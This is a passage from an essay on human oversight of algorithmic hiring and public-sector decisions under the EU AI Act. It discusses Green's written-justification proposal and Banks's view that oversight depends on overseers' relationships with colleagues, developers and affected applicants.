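Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but agencies would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. They could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the justification. Public approval makes sense for a court or a welfare office, but seems excessive for a company that buys hiring software. Requiring evidence is reasonable for both, though neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly does so.

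### Oversight as a matter of working relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, objects to treating oversight as an interaction between one person and one machine. Drawing on organisational research by Pakarinen and Huising, Banks argues that professionals develop and use their expertise through their dealings with other people. On this view, oversight depends on overseers' relationships with their colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

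Recruiters who compare notes with colleagues on odd rejections may realise that the applicants all come from the same factory. Banks expects AI to make such conversations rarer, since a confident score gives people less reason to ask a colleague. Talking to developers also helps, because they can explain what the tool does with a CV that lists only one employer, and the recruiter can tell them what a shift leader's job involves.

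The essay is an opinion piece and does not test whether better relationships lead overseers to catch more errors. But the idea fits how the nurses and the committee worked together at Michigan. The law can only partly provide such relationships. Even when Article 26 requires a company to send information to its provider, the provider's engineers can still dismiss a recruiter's hunch.

The Act modestly supports the relationship with affected people by requiring deployers to tell job applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. A rejected factory worker who knows about the tool can call the recruiter and ask how it assessed 25 years in one job. A few such calls in one week might alert the recruiter to a problem sooner than the monthly figures would.
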